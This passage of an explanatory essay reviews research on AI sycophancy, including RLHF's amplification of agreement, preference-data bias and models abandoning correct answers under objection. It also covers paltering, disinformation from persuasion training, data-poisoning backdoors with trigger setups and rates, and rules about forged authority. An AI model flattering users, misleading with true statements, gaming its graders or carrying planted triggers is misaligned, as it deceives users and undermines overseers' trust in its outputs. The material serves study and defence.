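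Some users soon regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written. But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. Relying on people's later opinions, as a goal based on final preferences does, may therefore miss the harm too. The study can't show whether training caused these patterns, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to let someone else decide. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds experimental evidence that people place more trust in a flattering model's ability and integrity.

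### How a small bias grows

More recent work explains how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into frequent flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. Agreement rises to about 40% if β is 1 and 65% if β is 2. If the scores were the other way round, the same training would make the model more truthful.

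Researchers tested public reward models on questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

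Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 would bring agreement back to 20%. But this requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

The bias in human ratings seems to be weaker than many researchers assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The results also depend heavily on whom developers ask and how. When users made mistaken moral claims, raters in Chatbot Arena,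 where people compare chatbots online, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries, slightly favoured disagreement.

The same study tested 14 models with and without a description of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Every proposal for value learning requires a system to have information about the people it serves, but that information can also help the system please them. The test used single replies to prepared messages, so it can't show how the effect changes over months of use.

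Human ratings may not be the only source of the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, then objected to each answer without giving a reason. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often, but that training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

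When the objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. Under Bayes' rule, an objection that favours another answer by 10 to 1 should overturn a belief held at 3 to 1, but not one held at 1,000 to 1. The models seem to have complied with the objection instead of weighing it as testimony.

Models can also win approval by means other than agreement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to win over audiences increased harmful behaviour in nine of ten cases. On a social media task, one model's disinformation rose by 188.6%, while another's fell.

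### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can also steer a model by tampering with its training data. Williams and colleagues warn that users could, deliberately or by accident, teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only in response to their own profile. Behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and an attacker can create one by adding "poisoned" examples to that data.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and another copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time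 when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Mistaking other digits for a 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

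The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. A more worrying experiment used examples of a model exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. A model trained only on these poisoned examples gave broadly harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time when given the instructions used in them. The rate was 15.7% when poisoned examples made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size. Under ordinary instructions, the model behaved about as well as the original.

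Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If Michael's name appears in every example, the training data doesn't show that the unusual behaviour depends on the name. Clean examples without the name provide the contrast. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

These results don't contradict theoretical guarantees that limit the damage from a given share of corrupt data, because those guarantees are upper bounds. But the results show that suspicious data may look harmless when tested separately. Weighing testimony carefully wouldn't help much either, because a list of numbers contains no claim about what anyone wants. The poisoned data change how the model responds without first giving it a false belief about its principal.

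The experiments used fairly small models, and the researchers controlled the whole training set, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. Most of the rates were measured at the end of training, so they don't show how long the backdoors would survive further training.

### Whose word should a model believe?

Someone who can't change the training data can still claim authority over a finished model, and developers have written rules for such cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It also asks for more scrutiny of requests to unlock behaviour than of requests to be more careful. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. It gives quoted text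 and tool output no authority by default, so a command on a web page counts only as information.

A request for caution deserves more trust than a request to unlock something dangerous, because obeying a forged one does less harm. Suppose that ignoring a genuine request of either kind does 10 units of harm, obeying a forged request for caution does 1, and obeying a forged request to unlock something dangerous does 100. The model should then obey the request for caution unless the chance of forgery exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. For the dangerous request, the limit is 10/110, or about 9%. These rules help little against Tom when he types on Anna's phone, because his message comes from the right account and only asks for dinner.

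A model may also fail to follow written rules. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Yao and colleagues found another tendency that such rules have to overcome. Before some of the multiple-choice questions, they added a sentence in which somebody recommended an answer. Every model was influenced more by "a professor who specializes in this topic" than by a source described as unreliable, even before any training on human preferences.

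Giving more weight to a professor is reasonable if the professor is real, but anyone can mention a professor who isn't. The test used relatively small open models and concerned facts rather than commands, so we can't infer from it how well Claude or ChatGPT follows its developer's rules about authority.

Rules about a system's role can also go wrong when another model applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge that scored its answers for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge instructed to downplay those values. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing preferences with the norms of a good assistant,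 as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't remove the incentive to flatter if the judge scores agreement as support.
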